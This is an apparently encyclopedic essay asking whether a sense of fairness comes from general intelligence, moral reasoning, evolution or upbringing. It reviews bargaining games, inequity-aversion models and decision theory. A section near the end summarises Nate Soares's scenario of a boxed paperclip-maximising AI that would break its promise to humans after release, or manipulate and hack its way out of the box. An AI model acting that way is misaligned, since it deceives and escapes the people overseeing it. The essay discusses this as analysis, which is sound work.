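# Is a sense of fairness a feature of general intelligence or of human evolution?

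## What a sense of fairness is and how it is measured

A sense of fairness is the set of emotions, judgements and behaviour with which someone responds to a division of benefits and burdens. People resent a share they consider too small, argue about who deserves what, and sometimes give up their own money to avoid an unfair split or to punish the person who proposed it. Philosophers have discussed fairness since antiquity, economists have measured it with bargaining games since the early 1980s, and biologists have tested other animals for it since 2003. Its origin is disputed. Any system with general intelligence, meaning the capacity to learn and solve problems across many domains, may come to care about fairness, or caring about it may depend on humans' particular evolutionary history.

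The answer is not obvious, because humans are the only generally intelligent beings whose fairness anyone has studied at length, and several things about them might produce a concern for fairness. They bargain with partners who can walk away, reason about principles, descend from ancestors who lived by cooperation, and spend a long childhood among people who correct them. We can't tell which of these matter by observing ordinary adults, so much of the evidence comes from young children, different cultures, other animals and artificial learning systems, where some of the possible causes are missing or take another form.

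### The parts of a sense of fairness

The precise definition of a sense of fairness is contested. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, name three parts that writers often include: an aversion to unequal division, judgements about how people should divide things, and a willingness to enforce those judgements. These parts can occur separately. Someone may dislike having less than a neighbour but have no view about what each of them should have, and a bystander may judge a division unfair without trying to change it.

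Most experiments study inequity aversion, the aversion to unequal division, because it shows in behaviour when an individual gives something up to avoid an unequal division. The aversion is called disadvantageous when the individual has less than the other, and advantageous when the individual has more. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, measured both forms with the Inequity Game. Two children sit face to face while an experimenter lays out sweets on two trays, one for each child. One child decides whether to pull a green handle, which delivers the sweets to both children, or a red handle, which tips them all into a middle bowl so that neither child gets any. By pulling the red handle, the deciding child gives up one sweet when the other child would get four, and four sweets when the other would get one. Children begin to refuse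 the smaller share at about four years of age and the larger share at about eight.

Such a refusal is evidence of a concern with fairness only if it rests on social comparison, which means judging one's own reward against another individual's. A child who sees a big pile may be disappointed by a small one, no matter who gets the big one. McAuliffe and colleagues tested this by running the game without a partner. Children still often refused one sweet when four lay on the opposite tray, though they refused more often when another child would have received the four. They refused the larger share almost only when another child was present. Refusing to be ahead is thus the clearer sign of a concern with fairness, and a study of individuals who refuse to be behind needs a comparison condition without a partner. The same doubt applies to the well-known experiment in which capuchin monkeys refused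 cucumber while a partner received grapes.

### What counts as a fair division

An unequal division can be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* starts from a definition in sixth-century Roman law, which describes justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". This leaves open what each person is due, and people commonly appeal to equality, merit (which philosophers usually call desert) or need. Suppose two people earn $10 by picking ten baskets of fruit. One filled seven of the baskets, and the other has a child to feed. An equal split gives each of them $5, a split by merit gives $7 to the person who picked more, and a split by need may give more than half to the parent. Aristotle appealed to merit when he argued that if there are fewer flutes than people who want to play them, the best players should have them.

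Populations differ in how they weigh these standards. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) covers about 65,000 people in sixty countries. It reports that the meritocratic view, that people may keep what they earn but not what they get by luck, is most common in Western countries, and that many countries also have substantial support for strict equality and for accepting all inequalities. According to *Luck or merit?*, a press summary from AlphaGalileo, participants considered bonuses for real online workers, which could depend on performance or on a lottery. On average, people accepted inequality more readily when it came from work, but acceptance of inequality due to luck was high in China and India. Researchers who count every departure from an equal split as unfair will therefore misjudge what some participants consider fair.

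People also call procedures fair. A coin toss is a fair way to decide which team bats first, although neither team had a claim to bat first and no independent standard exists for checking the result. When people divide a cake, they know in advance that equal slices are fair, and they can secure that result by having whoever cuts take the last slice. A criminal trial aims at a correct verdict and sometimes fails to reach it, but the procedure still has some value of its own, for example because it gives the accused a chance to speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, social psychologists have found that people often care more about being treated fairly by an institution than about how well they themselves do in the end. Measures that record only who got how much do not capture this part of fairness.

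### The ultimatum and dictator games

Most measurements in adults come from two simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player decides the split alone. Players are usually anonymous strangers, and they get their roles at random.

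If people cared only about their own money, responders would accept any positive amount, proposers would offer the smallest amount possible, and dictators would keep everything. Adults depart from this in both games. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites pooled results from many earlier experiments, in which ultimatum proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and responders reject 16% of positive offers. Dictators give away 28.3% on average, and 64% of them give something. The pattern persists when the stakes are higher. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) reports it in experiments from several countries, including a game in Indonesia over a sum worth three months of the players' income.

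Fairness concerns burdens as well as benefits, so in some versions of the games players divide a loss. For example, each player might start with 10, and then they must split a joint loss of 10. In other experiments, people have divided waiting time or electric shocks. Across 33 studies, Cochard and Flage found that when players divide a loss rather than a gain, dictators are slightly more generous and ultimatum responders demand more.

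The games are easier to interpret because they leave out merit and need. The money is a windfall, so nobody has earned a larger share, and neither player knows whether the other is in need. Fehr and Schmidt argue that equality is then the natural standard, because the players enter the laboratory as equals. Once a player has earned the role of dictator, for instance by doing well in a quiz, keeping more than half may reflect a judgement about merit rather than plain selfishness.

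### Behaving fairly, understanding fairness and caring about it

Observers cannot tell from an equal split alone why someone made it. Two animals of equal strength may end up with equal halves of a carcass because neither can push the other away, even if neither has any concept of fairness. An individual can also understand fairness and ignore it. A player who keeps all 10 in the dictator game may know that 5 each would have been fair. This difference between understanding fairness and caring about it is especially important for language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and then usually trained further to behave as assistants. People write about fairness a lot, so a model could learn to explain the idea well whether or not anything in the system gives weight to fair outcomes.

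Instrumental fairness means dividing fairly only as long as it benefits oneself. Intrinsic fairness means caring about a fair division for its own sake, even when an unfair one would be more profitable. Comparing the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer, with the dictator game, where the recipient can't, helps distinguish the two. Someone who offers 4 out of 10 in the ultimatum game but gives nothing as a dictator was fair only instrumentally.

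Comparing the games gives a rough idea of how much fair-looking behaviour is strategic. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* combined 96 results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games and found average offers of 42.6% and 30.6% respectively. The difference of 12 percentage points is a "strategic gift", the extra amount that proposers add because the other player can refuse. It ranged from about 6 points at the lowest level of economic development in the data to nearly 18 at the highest. Giving in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, is harder to interpret. Dictators might give to look good to the experimenter, though hiding their choices from the experimenter made no significant difference in these data.

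In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people accept or reject proposed splits of $10, and told some of them that their answers would train an AI proposer. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than a control group did. They expected to face the AI later, so they might have been trying to get better offers for themselves. In a second experiment, some participants knew that only other people would ever face the AI, but they still gave up money to make it fair. Self-interest does not explain that well. However, the amounts given up were small. In the first experiment, the bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $2 could cost no more than ten cents. Goodwill towards the strangers who would face the AI might also have motivated people as much as fairness did.

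### A model of inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt turned inequity aversion into a formula that economists have used ever since. For two players, where x is one's own payoff and y the other player's, the utility of an outcome (how much one values it) is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The formula starts with a person's own money and subtracts α (alpha) times the amount by which they are behind, or β (beta) times the amount by which they are ahead. A purely selfish person has an α and β of zero. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assumed that β is at least zero and less than one, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which they thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α. With an α of 4, a person who is behind will pay one dollar to make the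 person who is ahead lose 1.25 dollars.

The formula shows when a responder will reject money. Suppose the players have 10 to divide and the proposer offers s, an amount below 5. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − s, which leaves the responder behind by 10 − 2s. Accepting is then worth s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth zero. The responder accepts only if accepting is worth at least zero, which means

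s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 1, the threshold is 3.33, so this responder rejects an offer of 3 and accepts an offer of 4. An α of one third lowers the threshold to 2, and a selfish responder accepts any offer. The threshold stays below 5 however large α becomes, because an equal split involves no inequality.

Only β, the dislike of being ahead, affects what a dictator gives. Giving away one unit costs the dictator 1 and shrinks the lead by 2, which is worth 2β. The model therefore predicts that dictators split equally if their β is above one half and give nothing if it is below. Many dictators in experiments give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt conceded that some people's dislike of being ahead is probably not linear.

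The model does better at explaining a puzzle about markets. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers made competing offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds the responder was getting almost everything, although people in the same countries had divided money fairly evenly in the ultimatum game. Fehr and Schmidt showed that even strongly inequity-averse proposers would behave this way, because none of them can prevent an unequal outcome alone and each does better by outbidding the rest. Ruthless behaviour, like an even split, is therefore poor evidence of whether someone cares about fairness.

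Researchers have since estimated α and β for many groups. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. A responder with the average α would reject offers below about 2.41 out of 10. Estimates vary widely between studies and between people. About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, and a negative α describes someone who is glad to see a better-off person gain. A positive α with a negative β describes spite, a wish to be ahead. A person's α and β can also change with the situation, since estimates of α are higher and those of β lower when people play against each other than when they decide alone.

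The formula also doesn't identify a motive, because it includes payoffs but not intentions, procedures, merit or need. A responder may reject a low offer because they dislike the inequality or because they are angry at a greedy proposer, and the estimate of α reflects both. Fehr and Schmidt deliberately left out intentions to keep the model simple enough to apply to markets and groups.

### Four answers and their predictions

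Writers on the origin of these preferences give four main answers:

- **Bargaining logic:** any capable agent will settle on fair divisions when its partners can refuse a deal or leave for a better one.
- **Moral reasoning:** fairness is something that a sufficiently good reasoner can discover, much as it can discover a truth of arithmetic.
- **Evolved adaptation:** natural selection gave humans a sense of fairness because their ancestors depended on cooperation with people outside the family.
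- **Childhood learning:** people acquire a sense of fairness as they grow up, through experience with caregivers, playmates and local customs.

More than one of these answers can be true. The logic of bargaining may explain why selection favoured fair-minded ancestors, and selection may have given children the drives that make them learn fairness from others. But the answers lead to different expectations about children, other animals and machines.

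| Answer | Children | Other animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining logic | Share fairly once they grasp that a partner can refuse or leave, and less fairly with a powerless partner | Share fairly wherever they depend on partners who can leave | Learn to divide fairly with partners who can refuse, and stop when unfairness pays |
| Moral reasoning | Become fairer as their reasoning improves | Show no sense of fairness if they cannot reason about principles | Work out what is fair once they reason well enough, whatever their origin |
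| Evolved adaptation | Object to unfair shares early and in every culture, with little teaching | Show a sense of fairness only if their species has a similar history of cooperation | May understand fairness, but do not care about it unless designers build the care in or the system picks it up from humans |
| Childhood learning | Differ according to upbringing and culture | Show little of it, for want of the drives or the company from which children learn | Can come to care if they have suitable drives and something like an upbringing |

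## The case that bargaining leads any capable agent to fairness

Bargaining theory offers an explanation of fairness that assumes nothing about human nature. Agents with different aims can often gain by working together, but they have to agree on how to divide the gain, and each can usually walk away. If each party has enough power to block a bad deal by walking away, any agent that can plan ahead has a reason to propose fair deals, whether it is a person, a company or software.

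The ultimatum game reduces this situation to a single offer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares it to the sale of a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Any price in between benefits both, and the price determines how they divide the $3,000 gain. A buyer who convincingly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 of every $10 gained.

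### Why a self-interested responder might refuse money

The textbook prediction is that a selfish proposer makes a minimal offer and a selfish responder accepts it. This prediction comes from working backwards from the responder's decision. If the players divide $10 in whole dollars, the proposer keeps $9 and the responder gets $1. Game theorists call this the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every point the game could reach.

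The responder decides too late to affect the offer, as the textbook analysis assumes, but the proposer's prediction of that decision comes early enough to affect it. A proposer who knows that the responder will accept anything will offer $1. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject anything below $5, the best offer is $5, because keeping $5 is better than keeping nothing. The second responder earns more than the first and never has to refuse any money.

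This works only if the proposer can predict the responder's choice. People can learn about each other's policies from repeated dealings or gossip, and a program might be able to read another program's code. Decision theorists disagree about what a rational responder should do once it has received a low offer in a single game. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent should compare the effects of its possible acts, so it should accept $1 because that leaves it $1 richer. Under logical decision theory, a family of views that Yudkowsky helped to develop, an agent should choose as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in the mind of a proposer trying to predict it. Such a responder rejects the $1, because proposers will offer $1 to a responder they know would accept it.

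But predictability alone doesn't lead to an equal split. Yudkowsky points out that a responder who predictably rejects everything below $9 will get $9 from a proposer who adapts to this. If both players can commit to a demand, each has a reason to commit first and demand nearly everything. The case for fairness therefore depends on a policy that resists greedy proposers without rewarding greedy responders.

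### The probabilistic rejection rule

Yudkowsky suggests rejecting low offers some of the time. If the responder rejected every offer below $5, two agents could end up with nothing because one thought the fair share was $5 and the other thought it was $4.99. But proposers would take advantage of a responder who accepted every offer. The responder can avoid both problems by accepting low offers as often as it can without making them more profitable for the proposer than fair ones.

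Suppose that there is 10 to divide, that the responder considers 5 fair, and that the proposer offers x, which is less than 5. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer keeps 10 − x with probability p and gets nothing otherwise, so the proposer's expected gain is p(10 − x). A fair offer would have given the proposer 5. The low offer is unprofitable if p(10 − x) is less than 5, which means

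p < 5 / (10 − x)

The responder should therefore accept with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − x). Yudkowsky gets this probability by raising the fraction to the power of 1.01. For an offer of 4, the fraction is 5/6, and the responder accepts about 83% of the time. The proposer then expects 6 × 0.83 = 4.98, a little less than the 5 from an equal split, and the responder expects 4 × 0.83 = 3.32. The rule removes the proposer's incentive to offer less than half, but it doesn't make the two players' gains equal.

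Proposers can protect themselves in a similar way. If a responder accepts nothing below 9, a proposer could offer 9 half of the time and 1 the rest of the time. The responder then gets 4.50 on average, less than they would have received by being willing to accept 5. If both players follow such policies and both regard 5 as fair, neither gains by claiming more.

Under this rule, a responder offered 4 out of 10 rejects the offer 17% of the time, so the players lose an average of 1.7 that they could have shared. Yudkowsky accepted some loss because the mathematician Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining method can both avoid all waste and remove every incentive to misreport what one wants. The rule also does not follow from a more basic theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has formally derived a solution for two logical decision theorists facing each other,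 and he offers the rule as an informal suggestion.

*Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay that restates the rule, describes an attempt to use it at work. Its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% for the highest, 90% for an average one, 70% for one below average and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. The author got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. A commenter warned that in most other workplaces this would cause a lasting loss of trust, so the rule may need a partner who understands it. Another objected that a proposer could commit to a low offer before hearing who the responder was, too early for the responder's policy to affect it. A responder can answer this by treating low offers the same way whether or not the proposer committed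 to them early. That makes early commitment a bad policy for proposers in general, though it can't deter one who has already committed.

### How people respond to low offers

If people followed something like this rule, their acceptance rates would fall gradually as offers got smaller. Yudkowsky compares the rule with acceptance rates from the second experiment in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, by Calvillo and Burgeno (2015). They asked 306 students at a Californian university to respond to 20 offers, four at each level from $1 to $5 out of $10, and told them that a random subset of participants would be paid according to their decisions. The proposer's expected gain is the amount the proposer keeps multiplied by the acceptance rate.

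| Offer out of $10 | Acceptance rate among students | Proposer's expected gain | Acceptance rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% |

An equal split was the most profitable offer, so even a selfish proposer facing these students had a reason to be fair. Under the rule, a proposer expects just under $5 from every low offer. The students came close to this when offered $4, where the proposer's expected gain was only six cents less than from an equal split. They rejected lower offers much more often than the rule requires, which cut the expected gain from a $3 offer to $3.15.

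Yudkowsky suggests that harshness may make sense if some responders are too soft. Suppose most responders accept $3 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but soft ones accept it 90% of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, offering everyone $3 earns the proposer more than $5 on average. The other responders then have to reject $3 more often to make it unprofitable again. This would explain the direction of the difference, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

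Another result in the same data fits less well with the view that capable agents hold out for fair shares. Calvillo and Burgeno also gave the students a test of cognitive reflection, whose problems have tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball; many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who did better on the test accepted slightly more offers overall (a correlation of 0.14). Yudkowsky reads their graph as showing that roughly the top third accepted $4 about 92% of the time. A proposer facing only these students would expect to make more by offering $4 (an average of $5.52) than by offering $5 ($4.95).

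The correlation is small, and resisting a tempting answer is a different skill from bargaining. It is also unclear whether people reject low offers on impulse or after thought. Calvillo and Burgeno cite a study in which people accepted more unfair offers after a ten-minute delay, which suggests that anger drives rejection. In another study they cite, disrupting a brain region involved in self-control made people accept more unfair offers, which suggests that rejecting them takes effort. The bargaining argument doesn't require conscious calculation, because anger that reliably makes people refuse low offers deters proposers from making them just as well. Evolutionary models of bargaining examine how selection could favour such a reaction.

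Acceptance rates also depend on the set-up, so the rates in the table are not constants of human behaviour. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first experiment, 184 students from the same university each responded to a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted it, twice the rate in the second experiment.

### The same offer with different alternatives

A policy of rejecting low offers helps a responder because it leads proposers to make better ones. It gains the responder nothing when the proposer has no better offer to make. People who respond to this incentive should therefore accept a low offer from someone who could not have offered more.

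In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used a reduced ultimatum game to test whether responders' rejections depend on what else the proposer could have offered. The proposer chose between two divisions, one of which was always 8:2, with 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. Responders rejected 8:2 in 44% of cases when the alternative was 5:5, in 27% when it was 2:8, which would have left the proposer behind, and in 9% when it was 10:0. In every game, a responder offered 8:2 had the same choice between 2 and nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula includes only the payoffs, so it predicts the same rejection rate in each game.

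Later experiments found the same main effect, but some of their numbers differ. *The other side of the coin*, a study of the hormone oxytocin, found that people rejected 8:2 in 55% of cases when the proposer could have made a fair offer and in 22% when there was no alternative. The low rate of 9% is less certain. *Fairness overrides reputation* contrasts it with an experiment by Matthias Sutter, in which almost 28% of responders rejected 8:2 even though the only alternative was 10:0.

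People's judgements show a similar pattern. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of different divisions from −100 to +100. An 8:2 division averaged −72 when the proposer could have chosen any split, −48 when the only alternative was 2:8, −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when all the alternatives were worse for the responder. The students blamed proposers much less for making the most generous offer available. But they still rated an unavoidable 8:2 division as somewhat unkind, so the outcome mattered to them as well as the intention.

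Another explanation involves only outcomes, not the proposer's intentions. *Fairness in bargaining* (Bereby-Meyer and Niederle, 2005) describes a proposal by the economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels that people compare an offer with the most equal division available. An 8:2 split then seems fair if the alternative is 10:0 and unfair if it is 5:5.

Bereby-Meyer and Niederle tested outcome-based explanations with 90 people in three-player games. In some games, the proposer divided $10 with the responder, and a rejection gave money to the third player. In others, the proposer divided $10 between the responder and the third player, and a rejection gave money to the proposer. The sets of possible payoffs were the same, but responders rejected low offers more often when a rejection paid the third player. They were also more willing to accept a low offer when rejecting it would have paid the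 proposer $5 or $10 instead of nothing. This fits bargaining logic well, because a rejection that pays the proposer encourages low offers. However, in the first kind of game, responders rejected more often if the third player would get $5 than if they would get nothing. The third player's payoff doesn't affect the proposer's incentives, so deterrence cannot be the whole explanation.

### Nash's solution and Rubinstein's alternating offers

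The ultimatum game is an unusual way to bargain because only one person makes an offer, and only once. Without this restriction, two classic results in game theory lead to equal splits.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what two rational bargainers should agree on, whatever procedure they used. The only information in Nash's problem is the set of outcomes they could agree on, how much each of them values those outcomes, and each party's disagreement payoff, which is what they get if they reach no bargain. Nash required a solution to meet four conditions:

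- **Efficiency:** no other available agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry:** if the parties are in identical positions, they get equal amounts.
- **Independence of scale:** measuring one party's utility in different units does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the agreement.

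Nash proved that only one solution meets all four. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If they are dividing 10, both value money in proportion to its amount, and both get nothing without a deal, they maximise x(10 − x), where x is one party's share. The two factors add up to 10, so their product is largest when they are equal, and each party gets 5.

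Symmetry is one of the conditions, so a symmetrical result is unsurprising. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached a similar result without assuming symmetry, by modelling the bargaining itself. Two players take turns to make offers, and a player who rejects an offer makes a counter-offer in the next round. A payoff one round later is worth only a fraction δ (delta) of the same payoff now, and a more patient player has a higher δ.

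Suppose both have the same δ, and call the amount that a proposer can keep v. A responder who rejects will be the proposer in the next round and can keep v then, which is worth δv today. The current proposer therefore has to offer δv, and has no reason to offer more. That leaves v = 10 − δv, so

v = 10 / (1 + δ)

When δ is 0.5, the first proposer keeps 6.67 and the other player gets 3.33. When δ is 0.9, the shares are 5.26 and 4.74, and when it is 0.99, they are 5.03 and 4.97. The advantage of going first disappears as the players become more patient or exchange offers more quickly. The players agree immediately, and neither needs to care about fairness.

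A near-even split requires the players to be equally patient. If the first proposer's δ is 0.99 and the other player's is 0.95, the first proposer keeps about 8.40. The less patient player would lose more by holding out, and both players know it. Someone who needs money for this week's rent will often be the less patient one.

### Unequal power

Nash's solution also gives unequal shares when the parties have unequal alternatives. Imagine that a landowner and a labourer can produce 10 together. The landowner could produce 6 alone, and the labourer has no other work, so their disagreement payoffs are 6 and 0. If the landowner gets x, the solution maximises

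(x − 6)(10 − x)

These factors add up to 4, so their product is largest when each is 2. The landowner gets 8 and the labourer gets 2.

One could defend this as fair because cooperation adds 4 to what they could have produced separately and each gets half of the gain, but that defence takes the starting positions for granted. The solution is 8 and 2 whether the landowner worked for years to improve the land or drove the labourer's family off it. If the landowner could produce all 10 alone, the labourer would get nothing.

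Bargaining can even reward the ability to do harm. Suppose neither party can produce anything alone, but one can credibly threaten to inflict a loss of 4 on the other if they reach no agreement. The disagreement payoffs are then 0 and −4. The solution gives each party 7 more than their disagreement payoff, so the one who can make the threat gets 7 and the victim gets 3, which most people would call extortion.

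Yudkowsky's benchmark for fairness has the same weakness. He suggests that players might regard $5 as fair because it is their Shapley value, the average amount a player adds to the total across every order in which the players could join. In the landowner's case, the landowner adds 6 when joining first and 10 when joining second, which averages 8. The labourer adds nothing when joining first and 4 when joining second, which averages 2. A responder who used this benchmark with the probabilistic rule would defend the 8:2 split.

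The exact division depends on how the alternative works. In Rubinstein's model, if the landowner can earn 6 only by ending the talks for good, a threat to leave is credible only when the labourer offers less than 6. The labourer can therefore offer 6 and keep 4. This is better for the labourer than 8:2, but the landowner still gets more than half because of the alternative.

Whether bargaining leads to equality therefore depends on whether the parties have similar power. This limits how well the argument explains human fairness, because people often give something to those with no power over them, as most dictators do in the dictator game.

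### Which division counts as fair

Even between equally powerful parties, the probabilistic rule needs a fair share to start from. Call the responder's fair share F. The same derivation as before shows that the responder can make every lower offer unprofitable by accepting x with a probability just below

(10 − F) / (10 − x)

The formula does not require F to be 5. With an F of 8, the responder accepts an offer of 5 slightly less than 40% of the time, so the proposer's expected gain from that offer is slightly less than 2. A proposer who takes this policy as fixed does best by offering 8. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder who can announce a policy should settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. Under that policy, the proposer's best reply is to offer 6.67, which the responder accepts only 44% of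 the time. The responder's expected gain is then just under 3, less than the 5 from an even split. A responder who sets F at 8 avoids this problem.

Yudkowsky would answer that proposers should not give in to such demands. A proposer who believes that 5 is fair can offer 8 rarely enough that the responder would have done better by asking for 5. This answer works for someone who already knows that 5 is fair and 8 is greedy, but the responder may sincerely believe that 8 is fair and see the proposer's resistance as greed. Refusing anything below 5 is the same kind of act as refusing anything below 8, so only a prior standard of fairness can distinguish a reasonable refusal from a threat.

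The two fruit pickers earned $10 together, and one of them filled seven of the ten baskets. If that picker believes in merit and proposes a 7:3 split, a partner who believes in equality accepts slightly less than 71% of the time. The partner's expected gain is about $2.14, and rejections waste an average of $2.86. If the partner proposes an equal split instead, the picker who filled seven baskets accepts slightly less than 60% of the time, and each expects about $3. Both are following the rule in good faith, but both do worse than if they had agreed on either standard.

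An equal split has the advantage of being easy to find. Yudkowsky compares it to a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. When two strangers divide a windfall and have nothing else to go on, half each is the obvious choice. It becomes less obvious once they differ in effort, need or ownership, and Almås and colleagues found that people around the world weigh such differences differently.

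Nash's method doesn't settle these disagreements, and it treats need in a way that many people would consider perverse. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one is poor, so the first few dollars matter a lot to them and later ones matter less. If the poor person's utility is the square root of the money they get, x, and the other person values every dollar equally, the solution maximises √x · (10 − x). The poor person gets $3.33. They settle for less because they have more to lose if the talks fail. A standard based on need would give them more than half.

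Theorists who study the ultimatum game disagree about the reference point as well. *Reciprocity models revisited* compares two theories of kindness. In one, a proposer is kind if they give more than the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given, so an 8:2 offer is kind when the only alternative was 9:1. In Falk and Fischbacher's theory, the same offer is unkind because it falls short of an equal share, though less so because nothing better was available. If capable reasoners converge on shared moral answers, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch has suggested, they might also converge on a standard of fairness. But that standard would then come from their moral reasoning, with bargaining only enforcing it.

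### Fair only while it pays

An agent can follow all of this reasoning without caring about fairness, in which case its fairness is instrumental. Rubinstein's players want only their own share, and they divide equally because neither can get more. A responder who uses the probabilistic rule may reject an offer only because a reputation for rejecting such offers is profitable.

Falk and Fischbacher's model shows the difference clearly. In it, a number ρ (rho) measures how much a person wants to reward kindness and punish unkindness, and a selfish person has a ρ of zero. The proposer's best offer is the larger of two amounts. The first is the smallest offer the responder is sure to accept, which depends only on the responder's ρ. The second reflects how much the proposer wants a fair outcome, and depends only on the proposer's own ρ. A selfish proposer facing a responder with a ρ of 2 does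 best by offering about 36% of the sum, but gives nothing in the dictator game.

Rejecting unfair offers is not good evidence of intrinsic fairness. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* reports an experiment in which people played the ultimatum game, the dictator game, a trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Those who tended to reject unfair offers were no more likely to behave generously or cooperatively in the other games, so some people who refuse a bad deal are apparently willing to give one to others.

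A defender of the bargaining argument could reply that partners who can tell why an agent is being fair will prefer one that would stay fair even when it could cheat safely. A capable agent might then have a reason to become intrinsically fair. This strengthens the argument, but only if partners can see an agent's motives as well as its record. It also gives the agent no reason to care about those whose opinion of it doesn't affect it.

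### Powerful agents and weak ones

The largest imbalance of power discussed by writers on this subject is between humanity and a future AI system far more capable than people. Some hope that such a system would leave people a share of its resources, because good decision theory recommends cooperation. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who has worked on logical decision theory, argues that this hope rests on a misunderstanding. An agent that follows the theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agent cooperates with a partner whose choice depends on the agent's choice, but it betrays a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does.

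Soares imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Humans keep it in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half of the universe it could reach. The AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if the humans' decision to release it depends on whether it will. Suppose they don't understand how it works well enough to tell. They guess that there is a 50% chance of getting their half and decide that an expected quarter is worth the risk. They then release the AI whether or not it intends to keep the bargain, and it can make twice as many paperclips if it doesn't.

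In the ultimatum game, the probabilistic rule works because the responder sees the offer and can still refuse it, but the humans in Soares's example have to give up their only bargaining power before they find out what they will get. People who could reliably read an AI's intentions could make a real bargain with it, but Soares thinks they would hardly need one, since they would be close to knowing how to build an AI that treats them well unconditionally. Soares also expects that a sufficiently capable system would manipulate or hack its way out of the box, so the bargaining would never take place.

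The best reply is that the powerful agent may also have to deal with other powerful agents. A large company may honour its contract with a small supplier because its biggest customers would hear if it didn't. An AI that depends on other agents might likewise treat people fairly to show that it is a reliable partner. Soares accepts that an agent following logical decision theory would cooperate even with the rock if most of the other agents it expected to meet would betray anyone who took advantage of rocks. But he doubts that enough agents would do this, and points out that they would have to offer the AI more than it could gain by taking everything.

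The reply is more convincing for AI systems that still depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to operate, because they would lose a lot if relations broke down. It is weaker for a system that no longer needs people. Human safety would then depend on why the other powerful agents objected to exploitation. They might care about fairness for its own sake, but bargaining does not explain why they would. Or each might fear becoming the weak party one day, which would protect people only as long as the fear lasted.

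## The case that reason can discover what is fair

Bargaining theory doesn't supply the standard of fairness that negotiators need, and it gives them little reason to be fair to anyone who can't refuse a deal. Some philosophers think reason can fill both gaps. On their view, a good enough reasoner discovers what is fair much as it discovers that there is no largest prime number. Mathematicians on another planet would reach the same conclusion about primes, whatever their bodies or history, and perhaps the same conclusions about fairness.

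This view holds that good reasoners would agree on what is fair, and that an agent who knew what was fair would care about it. The first claim is about knowledge and the second is about motivation, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second.

### Principles that everyone could act on

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument that morality follows from reason alone. Much advice applies to people only because of their aims. Someone who has decided to catch the early train ought to set an alarm, but that advice no longer applies if they give up the trip. Kant thought that moral requirements, by contrast, are categorical, meaning that they apply to anyone with a rational will, whatever that person's aims.

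The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* breaks Kant's test for an action into four steps:

1. State the plan as a general policy, including its circumstances and its purpose.
2. Imagine a world in which every rational agent follows that policy by a law of nature.
3. Check whether the policy is even conceivable in that world.
4. If it is, check whether one could rationally will to act on it there.

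Kant's example is someone who borrows money by promising to repay it, without intending to. If everyone lied whenever it benefited them, nobody would take anyone's word, and there would be no practice of promising for the liar to exploit, so the policy fails at the third step. A policy of never helping anyone is conceivable as a universal law, but Kant thought it fails at the fourth step. On a common reading, this is because all people want to be happy and need others' help to achieve that.

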